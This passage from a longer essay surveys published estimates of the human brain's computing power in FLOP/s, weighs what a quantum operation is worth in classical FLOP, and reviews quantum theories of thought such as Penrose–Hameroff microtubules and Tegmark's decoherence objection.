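All of these ratios assume that the retina is typical nerve tissue. It probably learns less than the cortex, its cells have fewer connections, and its signals flow mostly in one direction, while the cortex has many loops. These differences suggest that the cortex needs more computing per cell. Moravec argued the opposite, that vision matters so much for survival that evolution has packed more computing into the retina than into average tissue. Markus Meister, who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that the retina is not particularly simple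 compared with other circuits.

### Does the retina only detect edges and motion?

Moravec's and Merkle's figures also depend on a short list of the retina's functions. Biologists have since found that the retina anticipates the path of moving objects, signals when an expected flash doesn't come, and adjusts to very large changes in brightness. Carlsmith therefore looked at two artificial neural networks that researchers had trained to predict the spikes of retinal ganglion cells in response to natural scenes.

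A three-layer network that Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained on salamander cells takes about 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict the responses of 2,500 cells at once, or roughly 10^7 per cell. A network that Batty and colleagues (2017) trained on primate cells takes about 10^8 per cell. A million ganglion cells would therefore take 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's estimate for the retina. Multiplying these totals by the ratios in the table gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

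Carlsmith rightly gave these numbers little weight. The computing per cell depends heavily on how many cells share the network. The salamander network still takes 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict just one cell, about 2,000 times what it takes per cell when it predicts 2,500. Nobody has run either network for a whole retina. Both networks also predict exact spikes, like the seven-layer network that imitates a single cortical neuron, and that may be harder than doing the retina's job.

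A comparison with image recognition also suggests that these networks are wasteful. The salamander network processes black-and-white patches of 50 by 50 pixels. With about half the computing, a network called EfficientNet-B2 can identify the main object in ten larger colour images a second, which requires detecting edges too.

### From image classifiers to the visual cortex

Carlsmith based his own estimate on the visual cortex, the brain region that processes signals from the eyes. He used EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person and needs about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that speed the network needs 10^10 FLOP/s.

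The estimate then requires a guess at how much larger the network would have to be to recognise objects as reliably as people do, since networks of this kind do much worse on photographs unlike those in their training. It also requires a guess at how much of the visual cortex's capacity goes to this task. For his middle estimate, Carlsmith multiplies the network's computing by 100, to 10^12 FLOP/s, and assumes that the task takes 1 per cent of the visual cortex. The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, so the task takes between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the whole brain. Dividing 10^12 by these fractions gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. With more extreme guesses, he gets a range of 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

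Some evidence suggests that the comparison is meaningful. In monkeys, Cadena and colleagues (2019) found that a network trained only to classify images could account for about half of the predictable variation in how neurons in the first visual area respond to pictures. A network trained directly on the recordings did no better. But the picture explained more than 15 per cent of the variation in only about half of the neurons, so most of the variation in the rest had some other cause.

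Carlsmith called his guesses "very made-up" and doubted whether the share of the cortex even has a true value. He compared it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Other versions of the functional method have the same weakness. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, reasoned in 2019 that a speech recogniser running at 10^9 FLOP/s did the work of at least 0.1 per cent of the brain, which puts the whole brain at 10^12 FLOP/s or less. Moravec supported his retina estimate with Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess, but gave no separate evidence for it.

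### What the brain's energy can pay for

The brain's energy use can put a limit on its activity even if we don't know what any part of it does. Merkle's limit of 2 × 10^15 one-millimetre jumps per second is based on the energy that an impulse uses for one jump along an insulated fibre. At rest, the inside of the fibre is electrically negative, and its membrane stores charge like a capacitor. A passing impulse discharges a stretch of membrane, which the cell must then recharge. The energy per jump is ½CV², or about 5 × 10^-15 joules, where C is the capacitance of the stretch (9 × 10^-13 farads) and V is the voltage (0.11 volts).

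Merkle put the brain's consumption at 25 watts and rounded it down to 10, because much of the energy does not go to useful computing. A watt is one joule per second, so all the impulses in the brain together can travel at most

10 ÷ (5 × 10^-15) = 2 × 10^15 millimetres per second.

He deliberately assumed small, well-insulated fibres. Larger or uninsulated ones use more energy per millimetre, so the true total should be lower.

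To turn millimetres into synaptic operations, Merkle needed the distance between synapses. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. Each synapse delays the signal by about a millisecond, so the signal can cross at most 100 synapses, and it probably travels about 100 millimetres. From this he got one synapse per millimetre, and 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations per second. But he followed the signal down a single chain of neurons, while each neuron sends its spike to thousands of synapses at once. With his spacing, a neuron with 5,000 output synapses would need five metres of fibre. Real fibres must pass many more synapses per millimetre, so his limit on distance is more reliable than his limit on synaptic operations.

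*Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016) describes a simpler energy budget by the physicist Karlheinz Meier. A spike uses about 10^-10 joules, and transmitting a signal at one synapse uses about 10^-14. If 10^11 neurons each fire once a second, the spikes use 10 watts. If 10^15 synapses each receive one signal a second, transmission uses another 10. The total of 20 watts is about what the brain consumes, so the brain has enough power for around 10^15 synaptic events per second but not 10^17.

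These calculations limit how many physical events can occur, but they don't determine how many FLOP each event is worth. Assuming an answer in advance can produce almost any result. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the power of a human mind would need 10 terawatts, about half the power humanity uses. An average computer operation then took 25 billionths of a joule, so Sandberg calculated that Krauss must have assumed the brain performs 4 × 10^20 operations per second, which is more than most published estimates.

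### Landauer's limit

Physics also limits how little energy computing can use, whatever the computer is made of. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information releases heat. A bit of memory is a physical system that can be in either of two states. Erasing it forces it into one particular state, whichever it was in before. This reduces the number of states the memory might be in, and so lowers its entropy. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the memory loses. They do this by absorbing heat of at least

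k × T × ln 2 per bit,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the absolute temperature, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain that uses 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Sandberg's higher limit, 1.6 × 10^22, comes from a value for the heat per bit that is less than half the correct one.

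A limit on erasures does not by itself limit FLOP/s, because computing does not have to erase anything. When a computer adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the 8, it loses information, since 8 could also have come from 2 and 6. If it also keeps the 3, it can recover the 5, so no information is lost. In principle, a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps like this, using some extra memory and time. A brain that worked this way could do far more than 7 × 10^21 operations per second on 20 watts.

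To get a limit on FLOP/s, Carlsmith also assumed that the smallest useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, or releases at least as much heat as erasing one would, and that one FLOP can replace such an operation. If both assumptions hold, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. If the brain's operations were like ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, each would erase at least 8 bits, and the limit would fall to about 10^21. If each erased about 500 bits, as present-day circuits do when multiplying 8-bit numbers, the limit would fall to 10^19.

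The assumption about heat is plausible because the brain releases far more heat than the limit requires. One spike in the cortex releases at least ten billion times as much heat as erasing a bit. One molecule of ATP, the fuel of cells, releases more than 30 times as much as erasing a bit, and the brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 such molecules a second. Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of them to do as much as one FLOP, which would make 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s enough to match the brain. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, thought that some processes in the brain might come close to reversibility, but he saw no sign in biology of what engineers in his field are trying to do.

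Sandberg reports a calculation suggesting that the brain may operate far below Landauer's limit. In a simple model of a neural network, Monteforte and Wolf found that about one bit of information is lost per spike. At one spike per neuron per second, the brain would lose only 10^11 bits a second, tens of billions of times fewer than the limit allows. Landauer's limit is therefore useful mainly against the very highest estimates, such as the 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s that comes from multiplying the seven-layer network's FLOP/s by the number of neurons, and can't help anyone choose between 10^15 and 10^17.

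### Moving data instead of computing

Another way to compare brains with computers is by how fast they move data, which already limits the largest brain simulations. One measure is traversed edges per second, or TEPS. In the TEPS test, a computer stores a huge random network of points joined by lines, called edges. It starts at one point, visits that point's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on, and its score is the number of edges it follows per second. The test requires constant searching through memory but hardly any arithmetic.

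AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* applies this measure to the brain by treating neurons as points, synapses as edges, and each spike that arrives at a synapse as one traversal:

(1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

This is the number of synaptic events per second. With this unit, nobody has to decide how many FLOP an event is worth. But following an edge may not be equivalent to delivering a spike, whose exact timing can carry extra information. The networks also differ, since a point in the test has 32 connections on average and a neuron has several thousand. However, many of the brain's connections are short, which should make its network easier for a computer to handle than a random one.

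AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that communication is scarcer than computation. As a computer grows, the connections needed to keep its processors in quick contact increase faster than the number of processors. The fibres that carry spikes also take up much of the brain's mass, and AI Impacts puts communication at 10 per cent or more of the brain's energy use. That share depends on whether synapses count as communication, since a synapse both passes a signal on and changes its strength. By one estimate for the cortex that Carlsmith cites, spikes use 16 per cent of the energy and synapses 44 per cent.

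AI Impacts also converted TEPS into FLOP/s. Eight leading supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, and at that ratio the brain's communication corresponds to 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But this assumes the brain has the same ratio of arithmetic to communication as those machines, and Carlsmith points out that the ratio has changed over time even among computers.

Christiano compared the brain with a V100, a graphics processor that performs 10^14 FLOP/s. He estimated that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. The V100 moves 10 times as much within the chip and 300 times as much to other chips. If the brain has a similar ratio of arithmetic to communication, its computing is equivalent to 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

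Comparing memory instead suggests a higher figure. At one byte per synapse, the brain stores 10^14 to 10^15 bytes, which is the memory of 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. Together, these perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Moravec thought memory confirmed his retina estimate, because 10^14 bytes and 10^14 instructions per second fitted the one-to-one ratio he found throughout the history of computers. That ratio has not lasted, since the V100 has only one byte for every 3,000 FLOP/s.

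### Comparing the estimates

| Source | Method | Unit, per second | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | Synapses × signals × bits | Operations | 10^17 |
| Merkle, 1989 | Synapses × impulses | Synaptic operations | 10^16 |
| Merkle, 1989 | Retina, scaled by neurons | Additions | 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Merkle, 1989 | Energy of nerve impulses | Millimetres travelled | At most 2 × 10^15 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | Instructions | 10^14 |
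| AI Impacts, 2015 | Spikes arriving at synapses | Traversed edges | 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Mechanistic method | FLOP | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Networks that predict the retina | FLOP | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Image classifier and visual cortex | FLOP | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Landauer's limit | Bit erasures | At most 7 × 10^21 |

Some of the estimates in the table are not independent of each other. Bostrom, AI Impacts, Carlsmith's mechanistic method and Merkle's 10^16 all multiply the number of synapses by a rate of signalling, so an error in either would affect all four. Merkle and Moravec both relied on robot vision for their figure of 100 steps per detection. The image classifier estimate uses neither synapse counts nor the retina, but it depends mostly on a guess about the visual cortex. Only the energy arguments avoid all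 of these inputs, and they give upper limits. They still overlap a little with the synapse calculations, because the low modern estimates of firing rates are based partly on the brain's energy supply.

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He gave a probability of less than 10 per cent that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. His median estimate was also about 10^15 FLOP/s for the type of brain-like model he thought best fitted the mechanistic evidence.

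He leaned towards low numbers partly because counting small components can greatly overestimate how much computing a machine does. A V100 chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a billion clock ticks a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 200,000 times its real speed. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's computing in the same way if large groups of neurons together represent a single quantity.

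His probabilities are tentative personal judgements. The experts he interviewed were not a representative sample of neuroscientists, and he suspected that his way of finding them favoured people sympathetic to low figures.

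## How many floating-point operations is a quantum operation worth?

Nearly all of these estimates describe the brain in ordinary steps or physical events, such as additions, instructions or spikes. In the April 2000 email, Yudkowsky also allowed for a brain that performs 10^17 quantum operations (qops) per second. To compare such a brain with an AI running on 10^15 FLOP/s, we need to know how many FLOP one qop is worth. A qop can be worth less than a hundredth of a FLOP or more than 10^16 FLOP, depending on how many qubits are entangled and what the operations are for.

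### Qubits, entanglement and gates

Physicists describe a qubit's superposition with two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1 at random, and the squared size of each amplitude is the probability of that result. If both amplitudes are about 0.71, each result has a probability of one half. Measurement destroys the superposition and leaves an ordinary bit. Amplitudes are complex numbers, and a computer stores each one as a pair of real numbers.

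Two qubits have four possible joint results (00, 01, 10 and 11), each with its own amplitude. If the qubits are independent, we can describe them separately and multiply to get the joint amplitudes, but this is impossible if they are entangled. Suppose that 00 and 11 have amplitudes of 0.71 and the other two have zero. Each qubit then gives a random result, but the two always agree, and separate descriptions would leave out that agreement. Every additional qubit doubles the number of joint results, so n entangled qubits generally need 2^n amplitudes, which is 1,024 for 10 qubits and about 1.1 × 10^15 for 50.

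A gate is an operation that changes the amplitudes, and each gate is one qop. A sequence of gates is a circuit. The Hadamard gate acts on one qubit and turns a definite 0 into an equal superposition of 0 and 1. The CNOT gate acts on two qubits. It flips one of them if the other is 1, and it can entangle them.

### What it takes to simulate a gate

The most direct way to simulate a quantum computer is to store every amplitude and update it after each gate. Häner and Steiger (2017), in *0.5 Petabyte Simulation of a 45-Qubit Quantum Circuit*, counted the arithmetic for a general single-qubit gate. Each new amplitude is a weighted sum of two old ones, which takes two complex multiplications of 6 FLOP each and one complex addition of 2 FLOP:

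2 × 6 + 2 = 14 FLOP per amplitude.

The gate acts on one qubit but can change all 2^n amplitudes, because that qubit is part of every joint result. The table shows the computing required if the brain's qubits formed isolated groups of a given size and performed 10^17 such gates a second in total.

| Qubits per group | Amplitudes | FLOP per gate | FLOP/s for 10^17 gates per second |
|---|---|---|---|
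| 1 | 2 | 28 | 2.8 × 10^18 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 14,000 | 1.4 × 10^21 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^16 | 1.6 × 10^33 |

For the same number of qops, groups of 50 qubits need about a trillion times as much computing as groups of 10. "10^17 qops" therefore has no fixed value in FLOP/s, and Yudkowsky did not say how many qubits he had in mind. His claim that 10^15 flops would be enough for an AI in either case rests on his opinion that intelligence doesn't need quantum effects, not on a conversion from qops to flops.

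Even these FLOP counts understate the difficulty of large simulations. In *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer*, De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues (2025) were the first to simulate a 50-qubit computer that can run any circuit. At full precision the amplitudes would have filled about 18 million gigabytes, eight times the memory available, so the researchers compressed each amplitude from 16 bytes to 2. A test of 55 operations then took 340 seconds on 16,384 processors of the German supercomputer JUPITER, or about six seconds per operation.

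The test needed about 9 × 10^17 FLOP by Häner and Steiger's count, which those processors could perform in little more than a second. The processors spent most of the time compressing amplitudes, waiting for memory and exchanging data. At six seconds per gate, simulating 10^17 gates a second on groups of 50 qubits would take about 6 × 10^17 such machines.

### Circuits that are easy to simulate

The factor of 2^n applies to one method of simulation, and other methods need far less computing for some circuits. JUPITER's test is an extreme case because it used only Hadamard gates, which never entangle qubits, and a final measurement. A program that tracked each qubit separately would store 100 amplitudes instead of 10^15 and use 28 FLOP per gate. De Raedt and colleagues chose these gates partly because they knew what the result should be and could use it to check the simulation.

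Entanglement alone doesn't make a circuit hard to simulate either. By the Gottesman–Knill theorem, an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of Clifford gates, such as the Hadamard and CNOT gates, if the qubits start as definite 0s and 1s. Such a circuit can entangle thousands of qubits, but the pattern is so regular that a table of about 4n² bits fully describes the state of n qubits. For 50 qubits this is about 10,000 bits, and each gate changes at most a few hundred of them. A circuit like this becomes hard to simulate only if it also includes non-Clifford gates, such as rotations by arbitrary angles.

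Programs that use tensor networks break the list of amplitudes into small linked pieces, which saves a lot of memory if the qubits are only weakly entangled. Another approach is to cut a circuit into smaller circuits and combine their results. De Raedt and colleagues cite a group that simulated up to 64 qubits this way with modest resources, but the number of smaller circuits grows exponentially with the number of gates cut.

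Better methods have already raised the limit on what ordinary computers can simulate. When Häner and Steiger wrote in 2017, researchers generally believed that even the largest supercomputers could not simulate 49 qubits. Later that year, *Pareto-Efficient Quantum Circuit Simulation Using Tensor Contraction Deferral* (2017) described simulations of 49-qubit circuits. So to convert the brain's qops into floating-point operations, we would need to know how many qubits it used, which gates it applied, and how strongly those gates entangled the qubits.

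### What can a quantum operation replace?

A simulation reproduces every amplitude, but someone who only wants the answer to a problem can use the best ordinary method for solving it. A quantum operation is then worth the number of ordinary steps it saves, which on most problems is none. A 50-qubit quantum computer may hold 10^15 amplitudes, but measuring it gives only 50 bits. A quantum algorithm is useful only if it makes the amplitudes of wrong answers mostly cancel before the measurement, and people know how to do this for only certain problems.

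The number of ordinary operations a quantum operation is worth depends on the size of the problem. To search N possibilities in no useful order, an ordinary computer needs about N checks, while a quantum computer running Grover's algorithm needs about √N. For a million possibilities, about a thousand quantum checks replace a million ordinary ones, so each is worth about a thousand. For a trillion possibilities, each is worth about a million.

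Shor's algorithm saves far more. It finds the prime factors of large numbers, which would break much of the encryption in use today. As the numbers get longer, the steps it needs grow moderately, while the steps needed by the best known ordinary methods grow almost exponentially. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) calls this strong evidence of a quantum advantage. It isn't proof, because nobody has shown that a fast ordinary method is impossible. If someone found one, Shor's algorithm would save much less.

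Savings this large require a problem with the right structure. Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, cite a result that, on problems without structure, N quantum steps can replace at most about N^4 ordinary ones. So we would need to know what problem the brain's qops were solving to say how many FLOP they saved.

### Ordinary arithmetic on a quantum computer

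For ordinary arithmetic, a qop is worth much less than one FLOP. To test accuracy, De Raedt and colleagues simulated a quantum circuit that adds 21,346,502 and 12,207,929. The circuit has 1,001 gates, but an ordinary processor can add these numbers in one step, so each gate is worth about a thousandth of an ordinary addition if all we want is the sum. Yet simulating the whole circuit took JUPITER 20 minutes, even after a change that nearly halved the time.

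Hoefler and colleagues compared multiplication on a graphics processor, the A100, with multiplication on an imagined quantum computer of the coming decades. They gave the quantum computer 10,000 error-corrected qubits and gates that take 10 microseconds. Multiplying two 16-bit floating-point numbers requires at least 200 three-qubit gates, one after another, which takes 2 milliseconds. It also occupies about 474 qubits, most of them preparing special states that the gates use up. The machine has room for 21 multiplications at a time, so it can do

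21 × 500 = 10,500 multiplications per second.

They put the A100 at 195 trillion operations per second, almost 19 billion times as many. At 200 gates per multiplication, even 10^17 qops per second would produce at most 5 × 10^14 multiplications per second, half the rate Yudkowsky allowed for his AI.

The comparison favours the quantum computer by treating additions as free and assuming that any qubit can interact directly with any other, which no known method of error correction allows without slowing the machine down. Even so, the difference in speed is large enough to cancel the benefit of Grover's algorithm in practice. If checking one possibility takes a single floating-point operation, the quantum computer would need several months to overtake one ordinary chip. Hoefler and colleagues concluded that a square-root saving is too small to be practical, and that this rules out many proposed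 quantum methods for machine learning.

Their comparison assumes that the ordinary chip does many operations at once. If each operation had to wait for the one before, the chip would be about 100,000 times slower and Grover's algorithm would look better, but they considered this case extremely unrealistic. They saw the most promise in problems with exponential savings and little data, such as simulating molecules and materials. The imagined quantum computer can read in only a ten-thousandth as much data per second as the A100, so it would be badly suited to searching a large database.

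### Counting physical changes instead

Physicists sometimes use "operation" for any change from one physical state to another that a measurement can tell apart from the first with certainty. A system's energy limits how fast it can make such changes. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least

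h ÷ 4E seconds

for one change, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. This gives a maximum of 4E/h changes per second for a system that switches back and forth between two states. A system that passes through a long series of different states can make at most half as many.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd applied the higher rate to a one-kilogram computer. He counted all the energy in its mass, which by E = mc² is 9 × 10^16 joules, and got a limit of about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. The limit doesn't depend on how the kilogram is arranged. Lloyd explained that ordinary computers fall far short of it because almost all their energy is locked up in the mass of their particles, and because they use billions of electrons to store one bit. He did not claim that anyone would ever reach it. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed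 limit* (2025) finds that only systems in very special states can change as fast as the theorem permits.

If Yudkowsky's qops were changes of this kind, 10^17 a second would be very few. The formula for a long series of states implies that a system needs only 3 × 10^-17 joules to make that many, about a three-hundredth of the energy that one signal at one synapse uses. But hardly any of these changes are useful computation. The molecules in a glass of water constantly collide and change state without solving any problem. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* includes a count in which every interaction between particles is at least one operation, but this count measures a computation only if we choose to regard the universe as a computer. A similar count for the brain would not help us estimate how many FLOP an AI needs.

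### How fast are real quantum computers?

Speed alone is a poor measure of a quantum computer, because errors in its qubits can reduce the output of a long circuit to noise. Error correction combines many physical qubits into one more reliable "logical" qubit. Preskill's *Beyond NISQ* (2025) therefore classifies future machines by how many quantum operations, or "quops", they can complete before errors ruin the result. Like FLOP, quops count operations, not operations per second. A "megaquop" machine could complete about a million, for example by taking 100 logical qubits through 10,000 rounds of gates. Preskill guessed that this would require tens of thousands of good physical qubits.

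Researchers have also proposed several counterparts to FLOP/s, which count different things. *Benchmarking fault-tolerant quantum computing hardware via QLOPS* (2025) counts logical operations per second. *CLOPS* (2026) counts layers per second, where each layer contains many two-qubit gates. *Using Azure Quantum Resource Estimator for Assessing Performance* (2023) multiplies the number of logical qubits by the number of clock ticks per second, and estimates that practical uses will need between 10^2 and 10^9 by this measure. The top of that range is a hundred million times smaller than 10^17.

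How much an operation is worth varies even among quantum computers. Rotating one qubit by an arbitrary angle is a single easy step on today's physical qubits. In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) expect error-corrected machines to need dozens of gates for the same rotation, with each gate taking tens or hundreds of basic steps.

To compare machines fairly, Proctor and colleagues ran the same kind of random circuit on four of the most advanced quantum computers. They counted each rotation as one operation and each CNOT gate as two, and looked for the largest circuit each machine could run reliably. They excluded circuits that were too short for their number of qubits. The speeds in the table allow for the extra runs needed to make up for errors. The last column is a rough calculation of the computing needed to simulate each machine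 at that speed, using 14 FLOP per amplitude.

| Machine | Qubits in circuit | Operations in circuit | Operations per second | FLOP/s to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | 6 | 216 | 2 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^10 |
| IBM ibm_boston | 6 | 204 | 3.1 × 10^5 | 3 × 10^8 |
| Quantinuum H2-1 | 12 | 1,320 | 353 | 2 × 10^7 |
| Quantinuum Helios-1 | 16 | 1,504 | 303 | 3 × 10^8 |
| Helios-1 with error correction | 4 | 40 | 4.9 | 1,000 |

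A laptop could simulate any of these circuits at full speed. Willow, by far the fastest machine, would have to be five billion times faster to reach 10^17 operations per second. Quantum computers have run other circuits, on more qubits, that are too large to simulate by brute force. But according to *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026), the recent experiments of this type used only a few thousand operations, and nobody can verify their results for circuits that ordinary computers can't simulate.

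Reliability is a bigger obstacle than speed. Proctor and colleagues calculated that factoring a 2,048-bit number in five days, which would break a common form of encryption, would require only 5,700 operations per second. Willow and ibm_boston are already faster than that. But the circuit would have 2.5 × 10^8 operations, about 100,000 times as many as today's machines can complete.

The largest reliable circuit has doubled in size about every 1.4 years on Quantinuum's machines and every 2.1 years on IBM's. At those rates, circuits large enough for useful problems would arrive between 2050 and 2070. Some hardware roadmaps project them for the early 2030s, which would require progress about four times as fast. Error correction could provide some of that acceleration. Proctor and colleagues projected that an error-corrected design with 50,000 physical qubits of roughly today's quality could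 complete up to 2.7 × 10^5 operations, compared with only about 330 on the same hardware without error correction.

The *Strategic Plan* expects broad practical benefits from machines that can complete 10^9 to 10^12 operations in total. A brain performing 10^17 qops per second would complete 10^12 in 10 microseconds.

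## Does human thought depend on quantum operations?

Quantum mechanics governs the molecules in a brain just as it governs the transistors in an ordinary laptop, which is not a quantum computer. To perform qops in the sense of Yudkowsky's email, a brain would have to keep superpositions or entanglement intact long enough to process information with them. Scientists have long presumed that warm, wet tissue makes this impossible, though a few have proposed ways it might happen.

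### Patel's search in DNA

Patel's proposal, which set off the exchange of April 2000, was about DNA. A cell copies DNA by adding one chemical letter at a time to a new strand. The letters come in four kinds, which float around at random, and only one kind fits each place. Patel (2000), in *Quantum Algorithms and the Genetic Code*, treated this as a search in which each attempted pairing is a yes-or-no question. One such question normally separates two possibilities. With Grover's algorithm, Q questions can pick out one of N possibilities, where

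(2Q + 1) × arcsin(1/√N) = 90°.

For one question, N is exactly 4, the number of different letters in DNA. For three questions, N is 20.2, and cells use three letters at a time to select among the 20 amino acids that make up proteins. Patel suggested that 4 and 20 evolved because they suit a quantum search, and that enzymes protect the search from disturbance.

Wiseman and Eisert (2007), in *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology*, replied that small numbers often match by chance. They found 3, 4, 20 and 21 together in an obscure list of numbers that look the same in two notations. They also doubted that the time saved would justify the trouble, since with four letters a cell could wait about twice as long.

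Patel has since moved away from the quantum version. In 2007 he had already noted, in *Towards Understanding the Origin of Genetic Languages*, that Grover's algorithm doesn't need every property of quantum dynamics. In *Understanding nature's selection of genetic languages*, Patel (2025) accepts that quantum superpositions are hard to sustain in living things and proposes ordinary vibrations instead. Ordinary waves can also be superposed, so they can carry out the search with the same number of questions. They need one mode of vibration for each possibility, so 4 modes replace 2 qubits, and 20 replace 5. Nobody can yet observe the pairing inside a cell closely enough to check whether either search happens.

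### Microtubules and the figure of 10^27

The best-known quantum theory of thought comes from the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff. Penrose started from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent system of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He argued that mathematicians can see the truth of such statements anyway, so their insight can't come from following rules as a computer does. Many critics have rejected this inference, as Litt, Eliasmith and colleagues note in *Is the Brain a Quantum Computer?* (2006). One difficulty is that the theorem covers only consistent systems, and nobody has shown that mathematicians' reasoning is consistent.

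Penrose and Hameroff placed the missing process in microtubules, hollow tubes 24 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape. The tube walls are made of a protein called tubulin. Its molecules come in pairs, called dimers, that can switch between different shapes. In the theory, a dimer can be in a superposition of two shapes. Each shape puts the dimer's mass in a slightly different place and so bends space and time differently. Penrose supposed that such a superposition is unstable and collapses by itself, sooner if more mass is involved. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, give a collapse time of half a second for a billion dimers spread over about a thousand neurons. These collapses are supposed to produce conscious moments and influence when neurons fire.

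A quantum computer could not supply the non-computable step that Penrose was looking for. Wiseman and Eisert point out that it can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't compute eventually. Penrose therefore had to appeal to a future theory that would unite quantum mechanics with gravity.

Microtubules are also the source of the largest figure in circulation for the brain's computing. Angelica (2008), in *Quantum entaglement, human cognitive capacity*, quotes its derivation from a 2006 book edited by the physicist Jack Tuszyński:

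10^7 dimers per neuron × 10^9 switches per second × 10^11 neurons = 10^27 operations per second.

This is ten billion times Yudkowsky's figure, but it counts how often dimers change shape, not quantum gates, and would be the same if every dimer were an ordinary bit. It also assumes that every dimer switches as fast as it can and that every switch contributes to thought. If each switch erased one bit, Landauer's limit implies that the brain would need at least 3 megawatts, but it runs on about 20 watts. So nearly all the switches would have to be reversible steps or random motion that computes nothing.

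### How long can a superposition last?

The main objection to quantum computing in the brain is decoherence, the loss of superposition through contact with the surroundings. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, gives the example of a tiny grain suspended in water in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart. The first water molecule to hit the grain carries away information about the grain's position, and from then on the grain behaves as if it had been in just one of the two places. A single collision hardly moves the grain, so even an object that is subject to almost no friction can decohere almost at once.

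Tegmark applied this to neurons. About a million sodium ions cross a neuron's membrane when it fires, so a neuron that was both firing and not firing would have a million ions on both sides at once. A collision with any of them would end the superposition. One ion would decohere in about 10^-14 seconds, and a million together in about 10^-20. For microtubules, he calculated that a kink in the electric charge along the tube could stay in a superposition of two positions for about 10^-13 seconds. A neuron takes around 10^-3 seconds to fire, which is ten billion times longer. He concluded that there is nothing fundamentally wrong with simulating neurons using classical physics.

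Hagan and colleagues agreed with Tegmark about neurons, which their theory does not require to be in superposition. But they objected that their theory does not involve superposed kinks either. It requires atomic nuclei to be displaced by about their own width, some ten million times less than the distance Tegmark assumed. Using this smaller distance and a different treatment of the electric forces, they calculated that a superposition would last 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds. They then supposed that a gel of actin, another protein, sometimes surrounds the microtubules and shields them from disturbances, which raised the calculated time to between 10^-2 and 10^-1 seconds.

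They also pointed out that under Tegmark's formula, superpositions last for less time at lower temperatures, although in practice they last longer. Rosa and Faber replied in *Quantum Models of Mind* that this criticism was wrong about the range of temperatures involved.

A more serious weakness of the longer decoherence times is that Hagan and colleagues calculated them using the electrical properties of a single tubulin dimer, while the theory needs something like a billion dimers in one superposition. An ion near any of those dimers could disturb the superposition, so it should decohere much sooner than a single dimer would.

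They suggested that the spiral arrangement of tubulin might correct errors. But according to Wiseman and Eisert, quantum error correction works only if the basic operations are already very reliable, realistically failing no more than about once in a thousand times. Wiseman and Eisert thought it unrealistic to expect this at body temperature.

Henry Stapp, another physicist with a quantum theory of mind, replied to Tegmark in *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), which has the same title as Tegmark's paper. He described a theory designed to work despite decoherence. But he stated that its quantum effects are not the ones quantum computers use, so the theory would not give the brain any qops.

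### Fisher's nuclear spins

Fisher (2015), in *Quantum Cognition*, accepted that almost everything in the brain decoheres too fast, but identified the spins of atomic nuclei as an exception. Spin makes some nuclei act like tiny magnets, and it interacts only weakly with its surroundings. Apart from hydrogen, phosphorus is the only common element in living tissue whose nuclear spin is undisturbed by electric fields, so he proposed phosphorus nuclei as the brain's qubits.

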